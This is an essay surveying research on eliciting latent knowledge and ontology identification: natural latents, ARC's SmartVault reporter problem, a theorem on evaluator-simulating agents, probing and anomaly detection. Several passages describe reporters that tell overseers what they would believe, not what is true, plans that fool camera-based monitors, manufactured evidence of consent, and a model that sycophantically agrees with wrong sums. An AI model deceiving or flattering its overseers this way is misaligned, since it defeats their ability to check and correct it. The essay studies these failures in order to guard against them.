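Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose it rains on half of all days in each of two villages, and both have the same weather on three days out of four. Alice explains this by wet spells, which she believes cover the district on half of all days. She gives each village about an 85% chance of rain during a wet spell and about a 15% chance otherwise. Bob has no concept of a wet spell. In his model, the second village's weather copies the first's, with an error one day in four.

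They predict exactly the same weather, and each fully explains the connection between the villages. But Alice can't work out from Bob's variable whether Tuesday was part of a wet spell, because rain in one village doesn't determine that. No other variable would give her the guarantee either. If a variable could be worked out from either village's weather alone, it would have to be the same every day, and a constant can't explain why the villages tend to agree. A record of air pressure might show whether wet spells are real. Without such a record, a wish to hold the fair outside a wet spell is in much the same position as a wish about ghosts.

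The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, while people use a capable AI system largely because it predicts better than they do. Alice and Bob only have to agree about X₁ and X₂, but near agreement may not be enough. Wentworth and Lorell give a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). A channel carries a message of a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the message comes out unchanged, Bob is almost certain that only noise comes out, and each gives the other's theory a chance of about one in a quadrillion. By the usual measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire message and Bob's is empty, a difference of a million bits.

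One reader replied that Alice and Bob live in very different worlds, so it's no surprise that they use different concepts. That seems fair, and it suggests that the measure of agreement is at fault. Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix, a specially constructed latent for which closer predictions guarantee closer agreement, although the guarantee weakens as the number of variables grows. To rely on the theorem, an overseer would still need to know more than the average gap between her predictions and the system's.

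Redundancy raises a different difficulty because it ties a concept to the evidence for it. Suppose the SmartVault's owner thinks of two tests for a diamond: whether it scratches glass and how well it conducts heat. In her model, real diamonds pass both and fakes fail both, so she can tell from either result whether the stone is real. By the theorem, any model that matches hers on the tests and accounts for the connection between their results must determine whether the stone is real in her sense. This is useful even if she never performs the tests.

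But suppose the system finds a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake good enough to pass both tests. Its model must determine whether the stone would pass, and in her model, passing is the same as being real. The guaranteed translation of "the diamond is there" is therefore "something that passes both tests is there". She could add a third test, but then she would be in the same position as the owner who kept adding cameras.

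Even when a translation is guaranteed to exist, someone still has to find it. If Bob simply records X₁, his record of every molecule determines the temperature even if he has never heard of temperature, but Alice would have to do all the calculation herself. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

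*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* constructs such a variable by replacing each observation with a new one, drawn at random given the others. The result comes close to the best natural latent available for those observations. But the method requires the full set of probabilities for all the observations, and it produces a collection of imitation observations that an overseer would still have to interpret. The supporting mathematics is also recent. In October 2025, Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* reported that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had found a mistake in an earlier proof about resampling, and gave a new proof that uses a different measure of error.

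### "Harm" and "consent"

Wentworth and Lorell mostly illustrate their theory with gases, dice and coins. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) observes that they very rarely discuss anything as abstract as friendship, loyalty or goodness, although much of the debate about AI is about such concepts. It proposes working through more varied examples, including monogamy and consciousness. "Harm" and "consent" would be good additions, since people often use them in rules for AI systems.

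Some particular harms probably come close to meeting the conditions. A doctor can usually recognise a badly broken leg from an X-ray or by watching the patient try to stand. Once she knows where and how badly the bone is broken, she can learn little more from the X-ray about how he will walk. An AI system that predicts both the X-ray and how he will walk will presumably have some internal variable that tracks the break, whatever form that variable takes.

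Harm in general is harder to define, because a broken leg, a slander and an emptied pension fund have no symptom in common. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) starts from the simpler question of what makes redness the same when it is a natural latent over the parts of a marker pen and also over the parts of a car. We can at least compare the light that the pen and the car reflect. Harms seem to have in common that they leave somebody worse off than she would otherwise have been, and we can't observe what would otherwise have happened. For example, a surgeon and a mugger could make exactly the same cut, but the surgeon's patient might have been worse off without it.

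"Harm" also expresses a judgement. A comment on *A Test Suite for Concepts* makes the same point about honesty and about words such as "pest" and "contamination", which have approval or disapproval built into them. Two agents could predict every observation identically and still disapprove of different things. The theorem covers only what follows from their predictions, so it does not guarantee that they would agree on what is harmful.

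However, an AI system that predicts what people say has to keep track of what they call harmful. Newspapers, courts and parents use the word in similar enough ways that a sample of their usage predicts much of the rest. "What English speakers call harm" might therefore be close to a natural latent over English writing, even if harm itself is not. This may be all an overseer needs for familiar cases, but it would help her much less with a plan whose effects nobody has discussed.

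Consent to an operation normally leaves several kinds of evidence, such as a signed form, the nurse's memory of the conversation and what the patient later tells her sister. These usually agree, so in an ordinary hospital they may be a good enough test of consent. But consent also requires that the patient understood the operation and was free to refuse. Suppose an AI system were so persuasive that patients signed whatever it recommended, thanked the nurse and told their sisters they were pleased. The evidence would still agree, but it would show only that the patients said they consented. An overseer who had defined consent by this evidence would approve every operation the system recommended.

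The legal side of consent may be easier to translate than the moral side, because every copy of a statute gives the same age, even though nothing in a person's development singles out the day she turns eighteen. It is also unclear whose consent should be sought. Another comment on *A Test Suite for Concepts* points out that people who set poisoned bait for ants don't usually think of it as dishonest, because they don't regard ants as creatures they communicate with. The commenter worries that a superintelligent AI might think of people in the same way. Such a system could fully understand what people mean by "consent" without using the concept in its own plans.

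"Harm" and "consent" may still be translatable even if they fail the conditions. Meeting the conditions would guarantee that every possible Bob has a variable that determines Alice's. Without that guarantee, the particular Bob she is dealing with may still have one. A system trained on an enormous amount of human writing is more likely than most to have such a variable, but the overseer would have to examine the system to establish that it does.

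## Can a model be trained to report what it knows in human terms?

Even if an examination showed that an AI system has an internal variable that encodes whether a patient consented, or whether a diamond is still in its vault, the overseer would still need to get the answer in words. Programmers can't write the translation from variables to words by hand if they don't know where in the network such variables are or what form they take. The obvious plan is to train the system to translate by rewarding good answers, as developers already do for other tasks.

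Christiano and colleagues divide the SmartVault predictor's work into two steps. The network first infers what is happening in the vault, then turns the result into predicted footage. They add a second output to the same network, called the reporter, which shares the first step but answers questions in English instead of producing video.

The training examples have to come from situations where people are sure of the answer. The developers therefore put a weak AI with easy-to-follow plans in charge of the vault. It sometimes interferes with the camera, but only clumsily. People watch the footage and answer questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The developers hope the reporter will keep answering correctly when a much stronger AI runs the vault and people can no longer check.

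### Two reporters with the same record

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for what could go wrong by assuming that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net. This is a diagram with a node for each variable, arrows showing which variables depend on which others, and probabilities for each dependence. The predictor's net has nodes for the planned actions, the footage so far and the footage to come. Between them are many other nodes, which might stand for anything from the position of a lump of carbon to the voltage on a wire. The predictor sets the actions and early footage to their known values, computes probabilities for all the other nodes, and reads off the later footage.

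A person's net has the same footage and actions but different nodes between them, such as "diamond on pedestal" and "camera working". A reporter has to fill in these human nodes, and it can do so in two ways.

The direct translator starts from the probabilities the predictor has computed for its own nodes. For each human node, a function turns the relevant predictor nodes into a value. The human simulator takes only the actions and the footage, including the footage the predictor expects, and works out what a person would infer from them using her own net.

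Suppose the stronger AI considers putting a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens while a thief takes the real one. The predictor gives a probability of 98% that the diamond ends up in the thief's bag, so the direct translator answers that it is gone. The human simulator reasons like someone who sees only the footage. She believes that 10% of robberies succeed, and that one successful thief in a hundred can also fake the picture. Since the footage shows the diamond, she puts the probability that it is still there at

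0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.999,

and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

| What happens | Training label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI locks the thief out | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Weak AI lets the thief take the diamond in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Weak AI lets the thief tape a child's drawing of the diamond over the lens | Gone | Gone | Gone |
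| Strong AI lets the thief cover the lens with a perfect photograph | None | Gone | Safe |

The human simulator and the direct translator both get every training example right, so they fit the labels equally well. If people mislabel even one example, the human simulator fits better, because it reproduces their mistake and the direct translator doesn't.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* acknowledges that a real network would be messier than a Bayes net, but argues that this is unlikely to make honest answers easier to get. A method that fails in the simple case should therefore not be trusted in a complicated one. This is a good reason to reject a claim that a method guarantees honest answers, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce the bad reporter.

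### Labels for harder cases

Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a better method as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. A single plausible situation defeats the proposal, even if it is unlikely, because they want a method that works however the predictor reasons. The method must also need only a little more computation than training the predictor alone. Otherwise, somebody could build the same system with less computation by leaving the method out.

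The builder's early proposals all try to label cases that a person watching the footage would get wrong. In one, a human operator attacks the vault and labels the footage according to what she did. A reporter that imitates a coworker watching the footage now makes mistakes in training. But the reporter could imitate a better coworker, who checks every video for all hundred weaknesses in the camera's software and finds the one the operator used. This reporter still reasons only in human concepts, and in training it catches everything the direct translator would. It fails later, when the stronger AI uses an attack those concepts don't cover, such as one based on undiscovered physics of transistors.

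The next proposal is to extend human concepts. AI assistants would speed up science by proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and explaining the results, and the operator would use what she learned to stage more advanced attacks. The proposal assumes, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and can be supervised successfully through schemes such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.

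Even so, training a network on data may be a more efficient way to gain knowledge than science. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Training a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might take far more resources. If the same is true of the vault, the predictor will know things that the assistants can't teach anyone with the resources available. A reporter that imitates the best-taught human will miss any attack that depends on those things.

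Instead of doing the science, people could adopt the best available model directly. In a speculative method called imitative generalization, a computer searches for the change to a person's Bayes net that would let her, with AI help, best predict the footage. If it works, she can use everything that training could have discovered with the same amount of computation.

But this search doesn't guarantee that she will keep the concepts she started with. The net that predicts best may have no node for "diamond" or "thief". She could then predict every pixel of the footage without being able to tell whether anyone had robbed her. The operator and the assistants fall short because people still know too little, but here she has all the knowledge she could want and can no longer express it in her original concepts.

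The owner of the vault would not be entirely helpless. Christiano and colleagues compare her position to that of people who receive the source code of their universe from aliens who are simulating it. Discovering the code might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code running in front of them, people might find themselves in it within a few years. The right match between the code and everyday life might be obvious once somebody found it. Christiano and colleagues don't count this as a solution, because they want to know how people would recognise the right match in any net they might receive. The owner therefore still has to solve the ontology identification problem.

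### Why perfect feedback is not enough

Each of these proposals extends the range of cases that people can label, but for each one the breaker finds a reporter that is right only within the new range. The theorem that Friedl and colleagues published in 2026 shows that this pattern is hard to avoid.

The situation can be represented with a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with two additional kinds of node: decisions, which an agent makes, and a utility, which scores the result. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when making it. In one example, an agent reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Nobody has measured the sunshine, so the developers can't make the score depend on it directly.

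An agent is robustly capable if it adopts the highest-scoring policy under every change in circumstances, such as the wind gauge jamming so that it always shows no wind. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. If a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, his call is honest but not truthful when they mislead him.

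Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, when a sufficiently capable agent has enough information to settle a question, its answer is honest exactly when it is true. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a reasonable way to train an honest agent.

In another of their examples, an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct from the verdicts of a human engineer. Suppose her verdicts are right for every piece of code used in training. Two different goals would then fit the training equally well:

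- U gives 1 point for the answer that the evidence makes most probable.
- Ũ gives 1 point for the answer that matches the engineer's verdict.

Throughout training, the same answers earn points under either goal. Later, somebody submits code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. An agent pursuing U answers that the code is faulty, while one pursuing Ũ answers that it is correct.

The theorem covers any evaluator who makes no mistakes in the training circumstances but would make some in others. It also assumes that the training strategy might produce any agent that is robustly capable in the training circumstances. The resulting agent may therefore simulate the evaluator instead of being honest.

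Perfect feedback doesn't teach the agent to report what is true rather than what the engineer would say, because the two never differ while she is always right. Flawed feedback is worse, because an agent that can predict the engineer's mistakes scores highest by repeating them. Under some further technical assumptions, Friedl and colleagues prove that every robustly capable agent will simulate her when the feedback is flawed in this way. Feedback alone would be safe only if it came from an evaluator who made no mistakes in any circumstances, and such an evaluator would have little need for the agent's reports.

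The theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is, and its assumption of indifference is strong, because training may be more likely to produce one agent than another that scores equally well. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first. It also describes experiments from 2023 in which strong models, trained on the flawed labels of weaker ones, avoided some but not all of the weaker models' errors. The strong models therefore scored below the maximum possible on their training labels, since reaching it would have required copying every predictable error.

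Developers can therefore try to choose between agents that give the same answers by favouring simpler or faster ones, or by looking inside the model. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from the model's internals as future work, but do not claim that it would succeed.

The theorem also leaves out ontology mismatch. It assumes that the agent and the developers share one set of variables and that every question refers clearly to one of them. The engineer knows what faulty code is but can't see the fault, so this is a missed instance of a familiar concept. The difficulty would therefore remain even if everything inside an AI system had a familiar name.

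When a system's concepts don't match the questioner's, it's hard even to say what an honest answer would be. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that doesn't map to anything in one's model of the world. If the woman who worries about the ghosts in her attic asks whether they are happy, a system with no ghosts in its model can't honestly answer yes or no. At best, it could explain what is wrong with the question.

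### Penalties for the wrong kind of reporter

Christiano and colleagues had already tried to favour the direct translator over the human simulator by penalising reporters for how they work. Penalising complexity seems promising because the human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while the direct translator only has to map the predictor's concepts onto human ones. But that mapping may have to grow with the predictor. If the predictor describes a room in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields, counting the people in it takes a longer function each time. The model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the human simulator may eventually be the simpler of the two.

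A penalty on computation time is meant to favor the direct translator, because the predictor has already done much of the translator's work, while the human simulator has to start again from the footage. However, reading an answer out of a net with ten trillion nodes could itself be slow, and the human simulator only has to reason well enough to answer the training questions. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes this approach as more hopeful than its earlier ideas, because well-chosen hard questions might still make translation faster than simulation.

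Another proposal is to reward reporters that answer from an early stage of the predictor's calculation, before it has worked out what the camera will show. Suppose a skilled thief tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if he can do so undetected. The predictor can first work out that the owner will notice nothing, and only later whether the thief will take the diamond. A reporter rewarded for answering early may treat the first result as evidence that the diamond is safe.

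A penalty on inconsistency compares answers across similar cases. Suppose two plans are almost identical, but in one the photograph slips and its edge comes into view. A human simulator would report tampering only in that case, which should make people suspicious. But a reporter could also learn to give answers that pass whatever consistency checks people can apply. The difficulty of doing this probably depends mostly on how people reason and not on the size of the predictor, so for a big enough predictor it might be easier than honest translation. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls this argument "very far from watertight."

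None of the penalties is guaranteed to work, but the counterexamples to them are less damaging than the counterexamples to better labels. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. He and his colleagues were no longer sure that the problem involved a fundamental difficulty rather than many technical ones. They expected to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem was hard. The later impossibility theorem helps explain why it is hard.

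### A dictionary that makes the teacher right

Even if one of the penalties worked and the reporter translated from the predictor's own nodes, it could still translate them incorrectly. Training rewards any interpretation of the nodes under which the teacher's answers are true, and there may be more than one.

For example, the predictor might have one node for what is on the pedestal and another for the pattern of light that reaches the lens. In every case that people can label confidently, the pedestal holds a diamond exactly when the light has the pattern a diamond would produce. A reporter could therefore translate "the diamond is on the pedestal" as "light with the diamond pattern reaches the lens". This reporter accurately reports something the predictor has computed, without simulating anybody's reasoning, but it still answers that the diamond is safe when the thief holds up his photograph.

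Some wrong dictionaries fit the labels only by luck, and more labels will rule them out. Suppose the predictor has 1,000 yes-or-no nodes that have nothing to do with diamonds, each equally likely to be on or off. If people label ten situations, each node has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so about one should match. A reporter could also use pairs of nodes, answering "yes" whenever the two agree. Of the 499,500 such pairs, about 490 should match all ten labels. With thirty labels, the chance that even one node or pair matches by luck is less than 1 in 2,000.

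However, more labels of the same kind won't distinguish the light pattern from the diamond. The camera is meant to show what is on the pedestal, and in every labelled case it either does so or fails in a way that people can see. If people also mislabel a few cases because they misread the picture, the light pattern will fit their labels better than the diamond does.

The two waste tanks posed a similar problem, but the tanks were identical. The light pattern and the diamond are quite different, so someone who looked inside the predictor might be able to tell them apart.

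One possible remedy is to train the reporter on explanations from people who study the inner workings of networks. They would explain what some parts of the predictor represent, and the reporter would learn to do the same for parts they had not examined. They could also follow a node from early in the predictor's training, when the network was simpler, and track its meaning as the network grew. But the reporter would also learn the experts' systematic errors, and experts still cannot explain large parts of current networks.

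### Reading knowledge from the inside

There is good evidence that models contain knowledge that doesn't appear in their answers. Harris and colleagues cite work by Azaria and Mitchell, who found in 2023 that a model's hidden activations can predict whether a statement is true even when the text is misleading. In 2022, Burns and colleagues found directions in a model's activations that tracked truth, without using any truth labels.

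In Anthropic's study of Claude, researchers went further and changed the activations as well as reading them. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", Claude gave a different number of legs. In other work, on "activation oracles" (2025), researchers train language models to explain the activations of other models, which comes close to building a reporter.

These methods use information that feedback on answers doesn't provide, so the theorem doesn't rule them out. But reading activations doesn't automatically separate what is true from what people believe. A probe trained on statements people have checked could learn to detect either one, because the two agree in all of its examples. Burns and colleagues found a direction without using labels, but someone still has to decide whether it represents truth or something that usually accompanies it.

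A sharper test is to change the predictor's activations. The owner could alter the node that represents what is on the pedestal while holding the actions and the predicted footage fixed. A direct translator would change its answer, but a human simulator would not, because it relies only on the actions and footage. The reporter that reads the light pattern would also keep its answer, provided the light was held fixed too. If the researchers can identify the node, they can detect both kinds of bad reporter without having to label a perfect theft.

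This test requires the researchers to know which node to alter. In Claude they could look for the word "spider", but a predictor with unfamiliar concepts might spread the diamond's position over thousands of unnamed nodes. To find the right ones, the researchers would first have to solve much of the ontology identification problem. A failed test would also be hard to interpret, because they may have altered the wrong nodes.

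The experiments are therefore most encouraging for missed instances. A model that has learned from human writing probably has some representation of tampering, and an overseer may be able to find that representation even when the model's answer doesn't mention tampering. But the researchers in these studies always had another way to check the facts they were trying to recover, and in most of the studies they knew beforehand what they were looking for.

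### How far could a guarantee extend?

Another objection concerns what a successful method for training reporters would imply. Suppose the method guarantees that a reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that it always answers "yes" correctly in at least one case that people could not have labelled. A developer could add that case to the labelled ones, train a new reporter, and repeat. If the guarantees held every time, the process could stop only when no cases were left to add.

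In one of the stranger cases, a plan replaces the diamond, atom by atom, with a perfect copy. If the owner means to sell the diamond, the copy is just as good, but if it belonged to her grandmother, she may feel that it is gone. The training labels recorded where a diamond was in cases where nobody could disagree, and contained nothing about why she wanted it. Yet a method with these guarantees would eventually have to decide whether her diamond is still in the vault in the way she would want. It is hard to see where it could have got the information to do so, which suggests that no such method exists.

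This argument is not a proof, and there are at least two objections to it. Real methods have small error rates, and errors accumulate. If each round has a 1% chance of adding a false "yes", the chance of completing 100 rounds without one is about 37%. A process can also improve forever without covering everything. A reporter that learned to recognise the diamond one centimetre further from the pedestal, then another half a centimetre, then another quarter, would never get beyond two centimetres.

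More fundamentally, repetition can't add evidence that was missing from the original labels. If those labels settled every case, a good enough method could have resolved all the cases at once; otherwise, the promise of a correct new answer in every round was too strong. On this view, the argument counts against an unlimited guarantee but not against reporters that are useful in a limited range of cases.

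The reporter could also answer "unclear" in doubtful cases, and the owner could choose only plans that get a definite "yes". This is close to the idea behind narrow elicitation. But the reporter would need to know which cases are doubtful. Shifting the diamond two centimetres to the left moves every atom in it and doesn't matter to anyone, while replacing each atom with an identical one may matter a great deal. To treat only the second case as doubtful, the reporter needs some idea of what people value in a diamond.

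### Training with a description of the judge

Harris and colleagues keep the flawed feedback but tell the model about the flaws. In their method, evaluation-conditioned training, each training prompt describes the judge whose standards the feedback reflects. When people use the model, the prompt describes a better judge than any in the training. The model should then give the answers such a judge would reward, if it has learned how answers depend on the judge and can extend that pattern to a better one.

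The researchers tried this in two small experiments. In the first, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political texts that were all strongly or moderately biased towards the progressive or conservative side. Some copies of the model saw the correct label for each text, some saw randomly shuffled labels, and others saw none. They then tested the models on 1,350 pairs of prompts that approached the same topic from opposite political sides, using the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training.

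In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to decide whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. The reward depended on how suggestible the judge was supposed to be. If the user's sum was wrong, the model earned 1 point for rejecting it and s points for accepting it, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training. If all values in this range are equally likely, accepting and rejecting a wrong sum earn the same on average, so a model that isn't told about the judge has no reason to reject it. In the test, the label described a judge with no suggestibility.

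| Training | Political even-handedness (%) | Wrong sums accepted (%) | Accuracy on sums (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 82.0 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| No labels | 49.8 | 47.9 | 51.5 |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| Correct labels | 64.8 | 21.6 | 73.8 |

Correct labels helped in both experiments and shuffled ones didn't, so the benefit came from what the labels meant, not from the extra text. In the political experiment, though, the original model scored highest. Training it on biased texts lowered its score by about 32 points, and correct labels prevented only 15 points of that drop. Harris and colleagues point out that the original model never saw the biased data, so its score doesn't show whether labels can counteract a bias. A developer who had the choice would still do better to leave the biased texts out. The grader was a Claude model closely related to the one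 that wrote the training texts, which may have affected the scores.

The arithmetic experiment comes closer to eliciting latent knowledge. A model of this kind can presumably add one-digit numbers, and the original model erred only by accepting wrong sums, so it was probably agreeing with the user against its own calculation. Changing the description of the judge often brought out the right answer. But the model responded strongly to this change in six of nine training runs, and in the other three it kept agreeing with the user.

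The researchers could check every fact in both experiments. They knew the correct sums, and a judge with no suggestibility is only slightly beyond the range the model saw during training. The owner of the SmartVault would want to describe a judge who knows everything that happens in the vault, including things no person could discover, but all the judges in her training examples would be people watching footage. A model could take the new label to mean an exceptionally careful person watching the same footage, and still be a human simulator. She couldn't tell from its answers, because an all-knowing judge and a very careful one would agree in every case she could check.

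## Is it enough to ask questions people already understand?

If someone finds a way to train an honest reporter, it might work only for questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. The SmartVault's owner could then find out whether her diamond is still there, but she couldn't ask about anything she has no words for. In the appendices to their report, Christiano and colleagues argue that this narrow elicitation has a good chance of being enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If they are right, overseers would never have to learn the AI's concepts.

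Their argument rests on four claims:

1. With honest answers to questions they already understand, people can tell whether they are alive, healthy and living the kind of life they want.
2. In a future that is going well, those questions have clear answers. If it has become unclear whether people are alive or happy, something has already gone wrong.
3. Harder questions, such as what to do with the distant future, can wait for later people who are wiser.
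4. In the meantime, AI systems can keep people safe and also gather the resources that those later people will need to act on their conclusions.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about clear answers. Suppose a plan ends with everyone's mind running on a computer. An overseer may not know whether these people have survived, but she doesn't need to know. She can pick a plan that leaves people in their bodies and let later generations decide whether to run minds on computers.

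Such caution can do harm. If someone had told a doctor in 1800 that surgeons would stop a patient's heart for an hour while a machine pumped her blood, he could not have said whether she was alive during the operation, so under this rule he would have refused it. Waiting does little harm when people can change their minds later, but this patient might have died of her heart disease before then.

Charlie Steiner raised a different worry in a comment on the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s announcement of the report. He accepted a method limited to judgements that people are competent to make, but objected to assuming that they are competent to make every judgement that matters until something goes wrong, because a search through many plans may push towards the limits of human judgement. ARC replied that the AI only has to avoid answers that are unambiguously bad. This is fair for borderline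 cases, but it doesn't help with a future that people would confidently but wrongly call good.

### Why do the people on camera look well?

Suppose an AI system predicts footage of healthy people going about their lives. The overseer would naturally assume that the system met these people's needs and the cameras recorded them living normally. Christiano and colleagues list other histories that would produce the same footage. The cameras may be pointing at a moving picture, or the figures may be automata or actors trained to seem happy. They may also be the original people, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

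In each of these histories, the footage could have shown almost anything, and someone deliberately made it show contented people. The overseer therefore asks why the footage looks the way it does. The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary explanation, "because the people are well", from all the others, but it doesn't have to describe the others. The overseer expects the ordinary explanation, so "by chance" or "for reasons beyond your understanding" is enough to warn her.

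A question about causes can have a clear answer even when a question about identity doesn't. Suppose a woman asks an AI whether she is sitting in the same chair as a minute ago. The AI models the world as constantly changing fields, and its model may contain no object that stays the same. If nobody touched the chair, the AI should still answer yes, because "it's the same chair" is how she explains why it looks the same. If somebody swapped it for a lookalike, that explanation is false, and the chair looks the same because he chose a good match. If he had instead replaced it one splinter at a time, philosophers could argue about whether it was still her chair, but the claim that nothing had happened to it would clearly be false.

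What the AI has to reveal depends on how much the person's own model explains. In one example, Alice asks Bob to pick a number from 1 to 10, and he says 7. Alice doesn't know that tiny machines in Bob's brain made him say it by changing the electrical field in a neuron. She never expected a reason beyond chance, so Christiano and colleagues accept "chance" as an answer. They treat the machines like the ordinary chemistry of neurons, which Alice doesn't understand either.

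Then she asks Bob for the capital of France, and he says Paris. This time she can explain his answer by saying that he learned it at school and is answering honestly. But if somebody has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that computes the answer, this explanation is false, and the reporter must not give it.

Even a mistaken theory can support some useful questions. Suppose the overseers blame flu on miasma, or bad air, while the AI knows about viruses. When ten people fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to confirm that miasma was present, because the outbreaks people blame on miasma have a real cause. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, they would like the AI to deny it, even though the pattern of illness is the same. They don't insist on either answer, because the idea of miasma is too vague for either to be unambiguously right. An overseer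 who is told that miasma was present may also open the windows but keep sharing cups, which can spread the virus.

When a concept is vague, a person can keep asking how something came about. If an AI assembles a strawberry from raw atoms, it's unclear whether the result is really a strawberry. But the person can ask whether it came from a plant, whether that plant grew from a seed, and so on, back to a plant that existed before the AI had done anything unusual and was clearly a real plant.

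In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano proposed a test for causal history. Researchers would collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. They would then look inside the predictor for an explanation of why it predicts a steady image, perhaps that light is bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. For each new plan, a program would check whether that explanation still accounts for the image.

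Under this test, even an atom-for-atom replica should count as abnormal. The atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because their arrangement withstands small disturbances. In a swap, the disturbance is enormous, and somebody has engineered the outcome to look like the original. The owner would learn of the swap without having to explain whether she values the stone for its price or because it was her grandmother's.

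Christiano acknowledged that he had no adequate definition of an "explanation". What is usual can also differ from what is good. A former ARC researcher gives an example in the post *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. A robber sends a swarm of microscopic robots to carry off the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond drops back into place. If no earlier case involved such robots, this legitimate defence may look as abnormal as putting a photograph in front of the lens. The researcher expects false alarms even when a thief just brings a new type of drill, though colleagues at ARC thought it would take something stranger. Vaniver, a commenter on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, suggested that in the typical important case people *want* things done for unusual reasons. The heart operation would be an example.

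As a fix, ARC proposes checking what happens when parts of a plan are left out. If the AI honestly defends the vault but skips half the steps, the thief may get away with the diamond, and every camera will show an empty pedestal. If the AI plans to tamper with two cameras and skips one, one camera will show a diamond and the other won't. Contradictory footage would therefore be a sign of tampering. But the former researcher points out that an AI defending the cameras against a thief would also produce contradictions if it defended only half of them. An AI that hired people to do the tampering might produce none, because skipping the hiring step would prevent all the tampering.

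Researchers have begun testing simpler detectors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) used models' internal features to flag cases that differed substantially from those in training, and found that some detectors worked well on some tasks. ARC itself has mostly put the idea on hold. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher, speaking for himself, writes that he can't begin to explain how the method would work and doubts that any of his colleagues can.

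### A chain of later selves

Knowing which plans keep people safe is not enough for an AI to choose among them. The overseer can't ask how good each plan's consequences are, because that question is far too broad for narrow elicitation. Christiano and colleagues propose that she instead choose a person to trust, who then chooses the next person to trust.

The AI considers many possible futures, most of which include a version of the overseer as she will be tomorrow. Two of these versions, H₁ and H′₁, come from futures that differ in whether the AI locks the front door tonight. The overseer asks plain questions about what happens to each version over the next 24 hours. If H′₁ misses a meal and H₁ doesn't, the overseer will probably prefer H₁. She doesn't try to work out where either choice leads in the long run.

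H₁ then picks H₂ from the same possible futures, asking the same sort of questions. Since H₁ doesn't exist yet, the AI has to predict her choice. H₂ picks H₃, and so on for a long time. Finally, the AI predicts how much the last person in the chain, H_limit, would like each action it could take today, and acts accordingly.

No one in the chain has to judge a period much longer than a day, but the last delegate may understand things that the first had no words for. The overseer can also pick someone else, for example if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely. She can also divide her trust among several candidates, which is safer if the one who looks best is unusually likely to choose badly.

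Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on several assumptions. It must be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI gathers resources. People must be content with AI systems that do the basics, as judged by present-day morality, and otherwise mostly wait for instructions. The AI must be able to reason about what people want, and the people must be basically reasonable.

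Small errors at each step could also lead the chain astray. The paper's reply is that everybody already runs this risk, because each day's choices help determine who a person will be tomorrow. That is true, but in ordinary life nobody searches thousands of possible tomorrows for the one a person will like best. The comparison is reassuring only if that search doesn't create new ways for the person to go wrong.

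Under this proposal, the AI mainly has to foresee that later people will be unhappy if they have lost control of their future. It doesn't have to predict their opinions in any detail. It can keep them safe, build up money and other influence on their behalf, and wait for them to say how to use it. An AI that wanted power for itself would have to plan in much the same way, so an equally capable aligned AI should be able to do so too.

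Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI alignment, raised two difficulties in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement. First, the chain could pass through futures that the AI thinks very unlikely, and an AI can be good at gaining influence without being good at predicting people in such futures. Second, H_limit will be busy with her own life. If the AI imagines copying her into a simulation to ask about a decision made long ago, the copy will know that she isn't in the real world, which might affect her answer.

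ARC replied that the delegates should closely resemble people who will actually exist, and that each should judge only her own future. But by the time a delegate sees that something is wrong, it may be too late to fix. For example, if the AI has failed to gather resources, nobody may notice until people need them. The AI would therefore have to consider later delegates' regrets when it acts today, which ARC concedes makes the scheme considerably more complicated.

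### When a clever plan looks like chance

Alice accepted "chance" as the reason Bob said 7, and no harm came of it. But the machines in his brain might also influence which books he picks up, whom he sits beside and when he loses patience. Alice would attribute each of these to chance too, and in ten years Bob could be a different person. Christiano and colleagues concede that narrow elicitation cannot distinguish noise from "a clever plan that works for reasons you don't understand."

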